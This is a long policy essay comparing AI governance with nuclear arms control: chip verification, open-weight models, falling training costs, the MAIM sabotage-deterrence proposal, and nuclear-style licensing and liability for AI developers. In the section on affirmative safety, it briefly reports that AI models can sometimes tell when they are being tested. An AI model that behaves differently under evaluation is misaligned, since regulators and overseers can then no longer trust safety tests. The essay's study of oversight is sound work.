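Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and much nuclear inspection depends on detecting it. While the INF Treaty was in force, the Soviet Union had two missiles with an identical first stage, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron readings, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) recounts. AI chips emit no such radiation, which Sastry and colleagues concede makes them harder than nuclear material to detect at ports and borders.

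Horowitz and Kahn pointed out in their AI Frontiers article that smugglers already move chips in large numbers. Smuggled chips don't appear in anyone's accounts, so outsiders can only estimate how many there are. Chips sold before an agreement starts are a similar problem, because a new register that records chips as they leave the factory would miss them. Nuclear inspectors dealt with this problem in South Africa. After the country joined the NPT in 1991, the IAEA worked back through years of plant records to judge whether it had declared all its bomb material.

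The best reply is that a few thousand missing chips don't matter much if the agreement is about the largest training runs. The secret 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP calculated earlier would need about 32,000 H100s, which would cost nearly $1 billion at $30,000 each and draw about 40 megawatts before cooling. With so few manufacturers, that many missing chips should show up in sales records.

Those sales records are useful only while the chips come from companies that share their records. Sastry and colleagues warn that American export controls give other countries a reason to build a supply chain without American parts. If China made all its own advanced chips, foreign sales records would reveal little about how many it had, and a treaty would need inspectors inside Chinese factories.

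IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control") disputes the idea that physical objects are easy to verify. Under New START, Washington and Moscow opened only part of their arsenals to inspection, and only after decades of negotiation. Other nuclear states allow no such inspections, although their warheads are also physical objects that could be counted. The article concludes that the main obstacle to arms control for AI is a lack of political will. This fairly corrects the view that radiation alone made nuclear arms control verifiable, but even with political agreement, inspectors would still need a way to find a warehouse of undeclared chips.

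### Models anyone can download

Sastry and colleagues found no obvious nuclear counterpart to the release of a model's weights, the parameters that training produces. Information about how to build a bomb has often not been enough for a country to get one, because it also needs the material and skilled people. Someone who downloads a model's weights already has the finished product. Sastry and colleagues write that a person with moderate expertise could use released weights to bypass the large compute requirements of training, which they consider a significant threat to any regime based on chips.

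Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January. They measured the lag using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

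Other measures give somewhat different lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 matched the closed GPT-5.4 on a different index after 3.4 months, though the best closed model was further ahead by then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If that correction applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be nearer eight months. By August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic its money.

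These estimates are all in months, and a treaty takes years to negotiate. But they describe conditions without an international agreement limiting training. Chip accounting is meant to detect a model during training, when regulators can still tell its developer to test it or keep it closed. Chips also limit how people can use a downloaded model, since someone with a few chips can run only a few copies. Neither safeguard helps once a dangerous model is public and one copy is enough to do the damage.

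Epoch's data raise a different difficulty for compute thresholds. The table gives its estimates for five models.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
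| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

A limit of 10^26 FLOP would have covered only Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly a hundredth of the compute, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. Epoch labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the scores of the four newer models are too close to rank with confidence. But only enormous errors in the estimates could account for a hundredfold gap.

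Some of the savings may depend on the expensive models. Developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. The small model's compute figure then leaves out the compute used to train the larger one, which is most of the total. If open developers rely on distillation, limits on the largest training runs would slow them down too, because they would have less to copy. Outsiders can't easily tell how much they rely on it, since companies often don't disclose how they trained a model.

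### Training that gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast this is happening. They used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To see how much capability extra compute adds when the training recipe stays the same, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe. They attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better recipes.

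Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The range is from no fall to fiftyfold, mostly because the results for the three families differed so much. A second method, which follows the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, gave an estimate of ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research, cites a range of two to six. Threefold is therefore a cautious figure, though not the lowest possible.

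At that rate, the run of 10^26 FLOP shrinks like this in two years:

Compute needed: 10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Chips needed for 90 days: 32,000 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 3,600

The hidden data center would then draw 4.5 megawatts instead of 40, and its chips would cost about $107 million instead of nearly $1 billion. At sixfold a year, the run would need only about 890 chips. A stock of smuggled chips too small for the run when the treaty began could be large enough two years later.

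Inspections get harder at the same pace. A random sample of 100 chips out of a million had a 96 percent chance of including at least one of the 32,000 on the secret run. With 3,600 chips on the run, the chance is about 30 percent, and inspectors would have to check around 900 chips to raise it back to 96 percent.

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink in this way. Skilled designers can use slightly less, but physics sets a minimum. If plutonium had behaved like training compute, the IAEA's significant quantity would have fallen from 8 kilograms to 0.9 in two years, and enough for nine bombs could have gone missing within a large plant's measurement error. Nuclear safeguards faced one comparable shock, when centrifuges replaced an older enrichment method that used far more electricity and needed huge buildings. Centrifuge plants are easier to hide, so safeguards had to adapt,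 but the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stayed roughly the same.

As algorithms improve, the same AI capability takes less compute, so an agreement could lower its compute threshold every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the amount of monitored compute has to grow, or start large, to keep catching the same capability. Inspectors would have to cover more companies and universities over time, many of them doing harmless work. The alternative is to slow algorithmic progress, which is why MIRI's draft treaty restricts research on better algorithms. Nuclear safeguards agreements never had to stop physicists from reducing the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb each year.

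### Computing after training

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more compute when it answers a question, so that it can work through a problem at length or try several solutions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this improves a system's outputs, and that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 yet does better on a range of tests, including PhD-level science questions.

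A threshold that counts only training compute doesn't account for capabilities a model gains after training. Forecasts can also miss these gains. Ho and colleagues found that extending a straight line through progress up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because developers adopted "reasoning" models, which do much more computing per answer.

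All this computing still happens on chips that an inventory would cover, but inspectors would struggle to recognize it. Data centers run models for customers all day, and an unusually demanding use of a dangerous model looks much like ordinary business. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because a reactor makes plutonium as it burns ordinary fuel, so they have to track spent fuel as well as fresh. But they can measure the plutonium in spent fuel, while no instrument measures how much more capable a model becomes when it runs longer on a problem.

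### Controls that buy time

Sastry and colleagues suggest that chip controls may determine when an AI capability becomes available, to whom and for what purposes, but they don't claim that controls can permanently stop it from spreading. They expect the controls to become less effective as hardware and software improve. They want society to use the delay to build defenses, with the help of the more powerful computers that governments can still oversee.

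Better algorithms help the companies with the most chips too, and the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. A rule whose compute threshold rose with the frontier could keep covering the newest models, even as older capabilities became available below the threshold. Defenders would get new abilities first and could, for example, use them to find and repair software flaws before attackers had them.

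Nuclear controls also give governments time to react. Inspectors watch a state's "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could enrich enough uranium for one weapon, which governments want to keep long. Breakout time will be about the same next year if the state has the same centrifuges and stockpile, but a state with the same chips will be able to train a better model by then.

As a rough estimate, chip controls could delay the spread of a capability that takes 32,000 chips today by four to seven years. MIRI's draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so the compute needed would have to fall 2,000-fold before such a group could develop the capability. That would take about seven years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and a little over four if it falls sixfold. The trend may not last, and Ho and colleagues warn that efficiency may improve at different rates for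 large and small training runs.

Covering only the frontier makes sense if the danger comes from being first, as when a government fears that a rival's lead will become a military advantage. It doesn't work if models become dangerous once they reach a fixed level of ability. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous after the frontier moved on, and within a few years many more people could train one like it without crossing the threshold.

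Buying time also fails if nobody can build the defenses before the delay ends, or if someone steals a closed model's weights and the delay drops to zero. The delay could shrink when it is most needed, because AI systems that automate AI research could find better algorithms faster. A delay of a few years is too short for MIRI, which thinks a halt may have to last for decades.

### More checks, more secrets exposed

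Monitoring more chips more closely could help controls keep up, but it could also create more opportunities for spying, a problem nuclear negotiators know well. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, and each visit would be a chance to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides disagreed about other issues too, and they never reached a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed on-site inspections.

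Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, begins *Proving the Negative* (2026) with this episode. He points out that three and seven were each a government's political judgment about how much doubt it could accept, and that neither number came from seismology.

Daley applies the lesson to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China would declare every large training run in advance but could train whatever they liked. To check the declarations, each country would want to know how many chips the other had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were running. The same information would show how quickly a country could mobilize its computers for a crisis, where its bottlenecks were and which buildings were used for secret work.

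Coe and Vaynman had already described this conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets. Daley's addition is that attempts to fix one side of it can make the other worse, in a loop:

1. A state fears that inspections will expose its secrets, so it limits what inspectors may see.
2. With less to go on, the other side is less sure that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement at home use the doubt to demand stricter proof.
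4. Stricter proof requires more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

Better AI monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, because the software that spots a forbidden training run can also find secrets in harmless-looking records. Summary reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computers are. These records could reveal much more when combined with satellite pictures, data on power use and job advertisements. States also have to worry about what a rival's future software will find in the records they hand over today.

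Falling training costs also make inspections more intrusive. If inspectors have to check 900 chips where 100 used to be enough, they must see nine times as much of the other side's computing to be as confident as before.

The test-ban debate also shows how opponents can use technical doubts. Scientists had found that an explosion in a large enough underground cavity would produce a weaker seismic signal. How much this would help a country cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, and argued that any remaining chance of cheating was reason enough to reject a ban. Daley expects similar arguments about what size of secret training run an AI agreement must be able to detect, and how quickly. Panda and McKeon warned AI researchers about this worst-case thinking.

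Daley thinks the loop can be slowed but not broken. He wants monitoring systems that separate the one fact the inspector needs from everything else and let the inspected side check what the inspector collected and kept. He cites research that reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. He also wants both sides to agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, so that nobody can invent another to test for whenever a deal is close.

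His argument explains how an agreement could fail but gives little indication of how often this happens. The history of nuclear testing offers some hope, since the joint experiments of 1988 helped bring verified limits on underground tests into effect in 1990. That was 27 years after Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a number of annual inspections between three and seven. An AI agreement like the one Daley imagines isn't under negotiation. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 has no means of verification or enforcement, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026).

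Daley recommends joint technical tests before any negotiation, modeled on the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He wants much shorter cycles for AI. Even if talks took only four years, if training costs fell threefold each year, the final treaty would need a threshold about 80 times lower than the one first proposed.

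## Where did the idea of deterring AI projects come from?

An AI treaty could take years to negotiate, so a government that expects a rival to build superintelligence sooner might turn to threats, which need no negotiation. The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Under MAIM, states would sabotage any rival's project that looked like a bid for dominance through AI, and the prospect of sabotage would discourage such bids. The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD).

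### Who proposed it

None of the three authors made a career in nuclear policy. When the paper appeared, McKay, in *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, described Dan Hendrycks as an AI safety expert, Eric Schmidt as a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang as the chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Their nuclear connections are personal. Wang grew up in Los Alamos, where his parents were physicists, and Schmidt wrote two books about AI with Henry Kissinger. Kissinger may well have influenced how Schmidt thinks about deterrence, but a table of authors' careers can't show that.

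The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, promoted the paper as drawing on the history of national security policy.

People worried about AI had already suggested attacking data centers. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in Time that countries should be willing to enforce an international moratorium by destroying a rogue data center with an airstrike. According to Hatz, Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This form of deterrence would protect data centers, whereas MAIM puts them at risk.

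### The argument

Hendrycks and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons so quickly that no rival could keep up. It might even find a way to escape nuclear retaliation.
2. Rivals couldn't trust its promises to use this power peacefully. If it lost control of the AI, they would be in danger anyway.
3. Rivals can stop the project. They could spy on it, secretly corrupt a training run, launch open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers.
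4. Each state knows this, so it expects a bid for dominance to fail and doesn't make one.

The third step is an "escalation ladder", a Cold War term for a series of increasingly severe responses. The paper combines deterrence with policies to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to stay economically competitive.

Each step in the argument could fail. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the argument into premises and puts the first, that China would expect an American lead to leave it powerless, at about 70 percent likely. Even then, China might not resort to sabotage. If sabotage and one further step were each 70 percent likely, given the steps before them, the whole argument would have about a one in three chance of holding.

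States' willingness to sabotage each other doesn't guarantee deterrence. MAIM succeeds only if the threat of sabotage makes attacks unnecessary. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) In the simplest version, which the two countries play once, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other no matter what its rival does, so both attack.

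### What deterrence needs

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists several requirements for deterrence by sabotage. States need clear red lines that they can monitor and communicate, the ability and will to carry out the threat, and a way to keep a limited attack from turning into a war. The table compares how well nuclear deterrence and MAIM meet these requirements.

| Condition | Deterring a nuclear attack | Deterring an AI project |
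|---|---|---|
| A visible line | A nuclear explosion is unmistakable | AI that designs its own successors looks much like other AI research from outside |
| Timely detection | Satellites and radar can spot missiles soon after launch | Spies must learn what is happening inside a developer's computers |
| A credible, effective response | Surviving weapons can destroy the attacker's cities | Sabotage may only delay a project |
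| Control of escalation | Both sides have reason not to fire first | One side has to attack first for the threat to mean anything |

The table makes nuclear deterrence look a little stronger than it is, since early-warning systems have raised false alarms and American promises to defend allies leave room for doubt. But deterrence of AI projects is weaker in every row.

### The line and how to see it

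Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the main criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Their proposed red line is "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs without human involvement. They think a state that automated research this way could leap ahead of rivals who had been only months behind.

They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This shows that rivals can tolerate uncertainty about how much damage would bring a response. The example doesn't help much with AI, because everyone would notice a blackout, while a laboratory could automate its research without anyone outside knowing.

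David Abecassis, who later helped write MIRI's draft treaty, argued that recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could set earlier red lines with wider safety margins. But earlier lines would cover more ordinary research, which would make an attack harder to justify.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, argues that watching a rival's progress is also harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admitted. Spies could help, and Hendrycks and Khoja say security at most AI companies is remarkably lax.

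Yet lax security would also let terrorists or small states steal the models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that a sabotage regime needs security strong enough to keep them out but weak enough to let rival governments in. An AI company can't easily aim for that level, because fixing a weakness that criminals exploit may also shut out the foreign spies whose access the regime relies on.

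### Would sabotage deter anyone?

On 13 March 2025, about a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, RAND published a critique of its argument for MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). At least two of the three critics had studied nuclear weapons professionally. Iskander Rehman had worked in the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy program, and Michael Mazarr had written a book about North Korea's bomb program.

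They argued that deterrence gives a state little incentive to halt its AI project. The state would lose much the same thing by halting as it would if a rival destroyed the project, so it may as well keep racing and hope the project survives.

A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why this matters. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs *I* to launch and has probability *π* of destroying the enemy's weapons. If it fails, retaliation costs *D*. Attacking pays only if success is worth more than:

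V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

If *I* is 1, *D* is 100, and the strike has a 10 percent chance of working (*π* = 0.1), success must be worth more than 910 to justify the strike. A large *D* and a small *π* deter it.

The same formula can describe a state racing for superintelligence under threat of sabotage. Let *I* be the cost of the project, *π* the chance of finishing it and *D* the extra damage that saboteurs do. Because they would destroy computers rather than cities, suppose *D* is only 1. A state with a 10 percent chance of finishing would go ahead for any prize worth more than 19. Raising that threshold back to 910 would require sabotage to succeed about 99.8 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that a threat to stop a project must be far more reliable than a threat to destroy a country to deter equally well.

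*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that in a race without sabotage, making the possible catastrophe worse doesn't make either state more willing to wait. A state that waits doesn't prevent a catastrophe, because its rival may still cause one.

In reply to Rehman and his colleagues, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop the race. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research. If rivals tie their threats to the riskiest methods, the state may choose safer ones. These benefits are real, but delaying and steering a rival is much less than the original claim that no power would dare attempt a grab for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja still believe that a state facing a robust response wouldn't try.

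The two sides also disagree about whether sabotage would work. Mazarr says in his later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think a saboteur has easier options. The largest data centers are too big and hot to put underground easily, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

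Whether sabotage can deter AI projects depends a lot on how concentrated AI development remains. A single attack could badly set back a project that needs one enormous data center, but saboteurs would have to keep attacking a project that can use many smaller sites or restart from a saved copy of the model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open question whether repeated sabotage is viable.

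### Who shoots first

Hendrycks and Khoja reject some comparisons with nuclear deterrence, including the one behind Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's complaint that sabotage is hard to trace. They say MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the saboteur or on retaliation, because it works by stopping a project before it succeeds. In strategists' terms, MAIM is deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that it will fail, while MAD is deterrence by punishment.

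They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. That is a closer parallel than MAD, but not an encouraging one, since those efforts hadn't succeeded by 2026. China, unlike Iran, also has nuclear weapons it could use to answer an attack.

Mazarr says MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", because MAD discouraged first strikes and MAIM makes them a policy. He quotes the earlier critique, in which the RAND researchers warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's research in near paranoia.

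Covert sabotage might be less dangerous than that suggests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes a partly favorable view of MAIM because mutual deterrence could slow both sides, while racing speeds them up. But if companies learned to resist hackers and saboteurs, the only threat left would be a missile attack, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. So improving a data center's computer security could make a bombing more likely.

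Interrupting chip supplies could be just as risky, because it could involve Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that many of these dangers exist and blame them on the race itself. They suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They argue that MAIM would reduce the danger by giving states limited responses and a way to discuss them beforehand.

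That defense is strongest if governments are already preparing to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr sees little sign of this so far. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Announcing a doctrine of sabotage could create the fear it's supposed to manage. But a sudden breakthrough could quickly change governments' minds and leave them little time to agree on limits.

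### Vulnerable data centers or protected ones

The later proposals from RAND also draw on the Cold War, but they recommend nearly the opposite of MAIM. Under Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather better intelligence, keep up its own AI development, and protect its computers and the rest of society, partly by hiding, dispersing and hardening data centers. Mazarr admits that promises alone wouldn't overcome the lack of trust between the two countries.

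In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want a more resilient AI industry and defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. They aren't trying to win the race or slow it down. Karl Mueller also co-wrote the first RAND critique, so their strategy continues that line of work.

Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, would discourage states from hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The disagreement comes from applying different parts of nuclear deterrence. Under MAD, cities had to stay exposed so that nobody would start a war, while the weapons needed to retaliate had to survive an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat data centers like the cities, and Mazarr treats them more like missile silos.

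Unlike a city, a data center could help a country dominate the world, and unlike a missile silo, it could become more powerful while the other side waits. Mazarr's strategy of protecting data centers therefore depends on a forecast about AI as much as MAIM does. If superintelligence arrives gradually, as he expects, protecting them makes sense because no single advance would be worth a war. If it arrives suddenly, protecting them could let one side gain a decisive lead while the other had no way to intervene.

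*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reduce the fear that might lead adversaries to attack, by persuading them that it wouldn't use a decisive AI advantage against them. They might not have to be certain of this, because a little more confidence could be enough to make war look like the worse choice. MAIM instead assumes that no such assurance would satisfy a rival.

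### Would AI end nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear experts lead the study of how AI affects nuclear deterrence, which is a separate question. They ask whether AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, mislead early-warning systems or rush a leader into a launch. The Biden-Xi statement on human control belongs to this work, as do the studies of nuclear command by Lin and Ford. These experts are mainly trying to prevent nuclear war and may have no opinion on whether anyone should attack a data center.

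The case for MAIM starts with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja say a state that was the only one with superintelligence might undermine that deterrence altogether. If it couldn't do that, a nuclear-armed rival would have much less reason to panic about falling behind.

James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist known for his work on the causes of war, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that even a country without AGI would have many ways to keep its power to retaliate. It could, for example, disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks so that hackers couldn't reach them. If its rival built a perfect missile shield, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's cities, much as smugglers get huge quantities of drugs across borders. A state that could still destroy a few cities would be dangerous to invade, whatever drones the invader had.

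Fearon says he broadly agrees with Edward Geist, the nuclear specialist who wrote about the AI arms race in 2016. In his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Geist examines whether AI would make a successful disarming strike possible, and he thinks it wouldn't. IAPS also doubts that tiny drones could block every missile launcher, and notes that dozens of warheads might remain.

These arguments don't prove that superintelligence would be safe for nuclear-armed rivals. Fearon complains that a debate can't guide policy if it assumes AGI can do anything physics allows, but people who expect superintelligence may answer that its inventions are unpredictable by definition. Fearon also thinks the more serious danger is that AGI would help terrorists and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. MAIM threatens data centers, so it wouldn't deter terrorists who don't have one.

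In his own chapter of the same collection, Mueller points out that stability also depends on what decision-makers believe. A government might attack a rival's AI project because it wrongly thought its own nuclear weapons were about to become useless. Nuclear experts could make that mistake less likely by explaining how hard a disarming strike would be, which would also weaken the case for MAIM.

### Threats and treaties

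Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that governments could begin deterrence without lengthy treaty negotiations, which they presented as an advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They hope the threat of sabotage would lead governments to prefer inspections.

Nuclear history offers some support for this hope. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defenses so that both superpowers would stay vulnerable to retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses it as a parallel for restraint in protecting AI projects. As a precedent for openness, the paper cites the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory.

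Threats of sabotage can also make a treaty harder to get. Chip accounting would require a state to declare where its chips are, and a state that expects sabotage would see those locations as a list of targets. It would have good reason to leave sites off the list or spread its chips among many buildings, which would make inspectors' work much harder. Governments probably wouldn't hand over the information a treaty needs unless the treaty restricted sabotage.

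In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage would allow a coalition, in extreme cases, to threaten military action against a country that violated well-defined safety standards. He contrasts this with preemptive strikes, which he thinks become tempting partly because no such standards exist. MIRI's draft treaty is close to his model, since members could disrupt a forbidden project. Under the minimal form of MAIM, however, each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

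Critics of nuclear-style AI governance therefore combine two models that states can adopt separately. Governments can accept limits and let others verify their compliance, or they can make no promises and threaten each other's projects. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually did both, but they had threatened each other with nuclear weapons for more than twenty years before signing their first agreements limiting strategic arms in 1972.

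## Do nuclear-inspired proposals neglect companies and domestic law?

Critics say nuclear-style proposals overlook the companies that build most advanced AI, and the domestic law that could control them, because arms treaties and threats of sabotage are aimed at governments. But private companies also run many nuclear power plants, and much of nuclear law exists to control those companies.

### How nuclear law reaches companies

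In the United States, a company can't build or run a reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can also shut a plant down. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. Operators must tell the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency. For many less serious events, they have 60 days to file a written report, which other plants can learn from.

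IAEA safeguards depend on national law too. A state that accepts full safeguards must run its own system of accounting for nuclear material and pass companies' figures on to the IAEA. The IAEA can't fine a power company, so it raises discrepancies in the figures with the government.

After a nuclear accident, the operator usually has to compensate victims even if it did nothing wrong, and it must carry insurance for this. Most countries limit how much it can owe. In the US, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets the limit at the most insurance the industry can get, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). Many European countries follow the Paris Convention. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three layers of cover under it, which add up to €1.5 billion: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from member states together.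 Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has cost many times as much, so a limit like this can leave taxpayers or victims with most of the bill.

The Paris Convention is a treaty between states, but its main subject is what companies owe to the people they harm. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires members to license their nuclear plants and keep an independent regulator. It gives the license holder the main responsibility for safety. Members review each other's reports, and no international inspector visits to enforce the rules. Someone who borrows from nuclear governance could therefore recommend a treaty, a license for companies, or a treaty that requires licenses.

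### Lessons from nuclear power plants

AI researchers were late to study domestic nuclear safety regulation. In her review of 43 works, Hatz cites seven on the subject, all from 2024 or 2025. Critics who complained in 2023 that the nuclear comparison was mostly about international agencies were therefore at least partly right.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), one of the seven, would require developers of high-risk AI to prove to a regulator that their work keeps certain risks below set levels. Without such a rule, a company can release a model that nobody has shown to be dangerous. The NRC sets a similar limit for nuclear reactors, whose designs must have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. If the roughly 95 American reactors were all at that limit, the country could expect about one such accident per century.

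Wasil and colleagues suggest, only as an illustration, a limit of 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. Unlike the reactor figure, this number has no unit of time. If the limit applied to each model and companies released 100 such models a year, the combined risk could reach about 1 in 1,000 a year.

Developers would also struggle to show that a model meets the limit. Reactor engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has failure rates for an AI agent's decisions. Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence from a model's behavior, its internal workings and the way its developer trained it. They admit that models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them, and that as of 2024 research on models' internal workings had produced nothing that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case.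 Depending on how strict they were, regulators might therefore approve no advanced models at all or accept whatever risk estimate a company put forward.

Inspectors may find it easier to judge an AI company than its model, because they can find out whether managers ignore warnings without understanding how the model works. The IAEA sends teams of experts to nuclear plants to assess their safety culture by watching staff at work, interviewing them and looking at how managers made past decisions. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar reviews for AI developers, along with checks on computer security and emergency plans.

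In 2025, Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, also drew lessons from nuclear power. By Hatz's account, they want a single outside body with a clear mandate and technical expertise to oversee AI systems during development, testing and use. It would rely where possible on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that software stays within set limits. Nuclear regulators rarely face a machine whose designers can't explain its behavior, and proof would be a good answer to that problem. But Wasil and colleagues found few examples of such proofs for the most advanced AI.

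### Making developers pay

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), independent researcher Cristian Trout proposes applying the nuclear industry's liability rules to AI developers. A developer would be liable, even if it had been careful, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims could sue only the developer, so insurers would not have to cover many companies for the same accident. The law would require the developer to carry insurance and cap its total liability.

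Without insurance, the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on a company that could never pay the damages. Suppose a company worth $20 billion runs a 1 percent risk each year of causing $200 billion in damage. The average damage is $2 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its average loss is $200 million a year, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If it had to insure the full $200 billion, the premium would be at least $2 billion a year, and the company could save money by making its AI safer. The same problem exists for any developer that could do more damage than it can pay for.

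Trout also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. American Nuclear Insurers, the only company that insures US nuclear operators against claims by outsiders, sends specialized engineers to inspect plants. The industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also inspects them. When one power company ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

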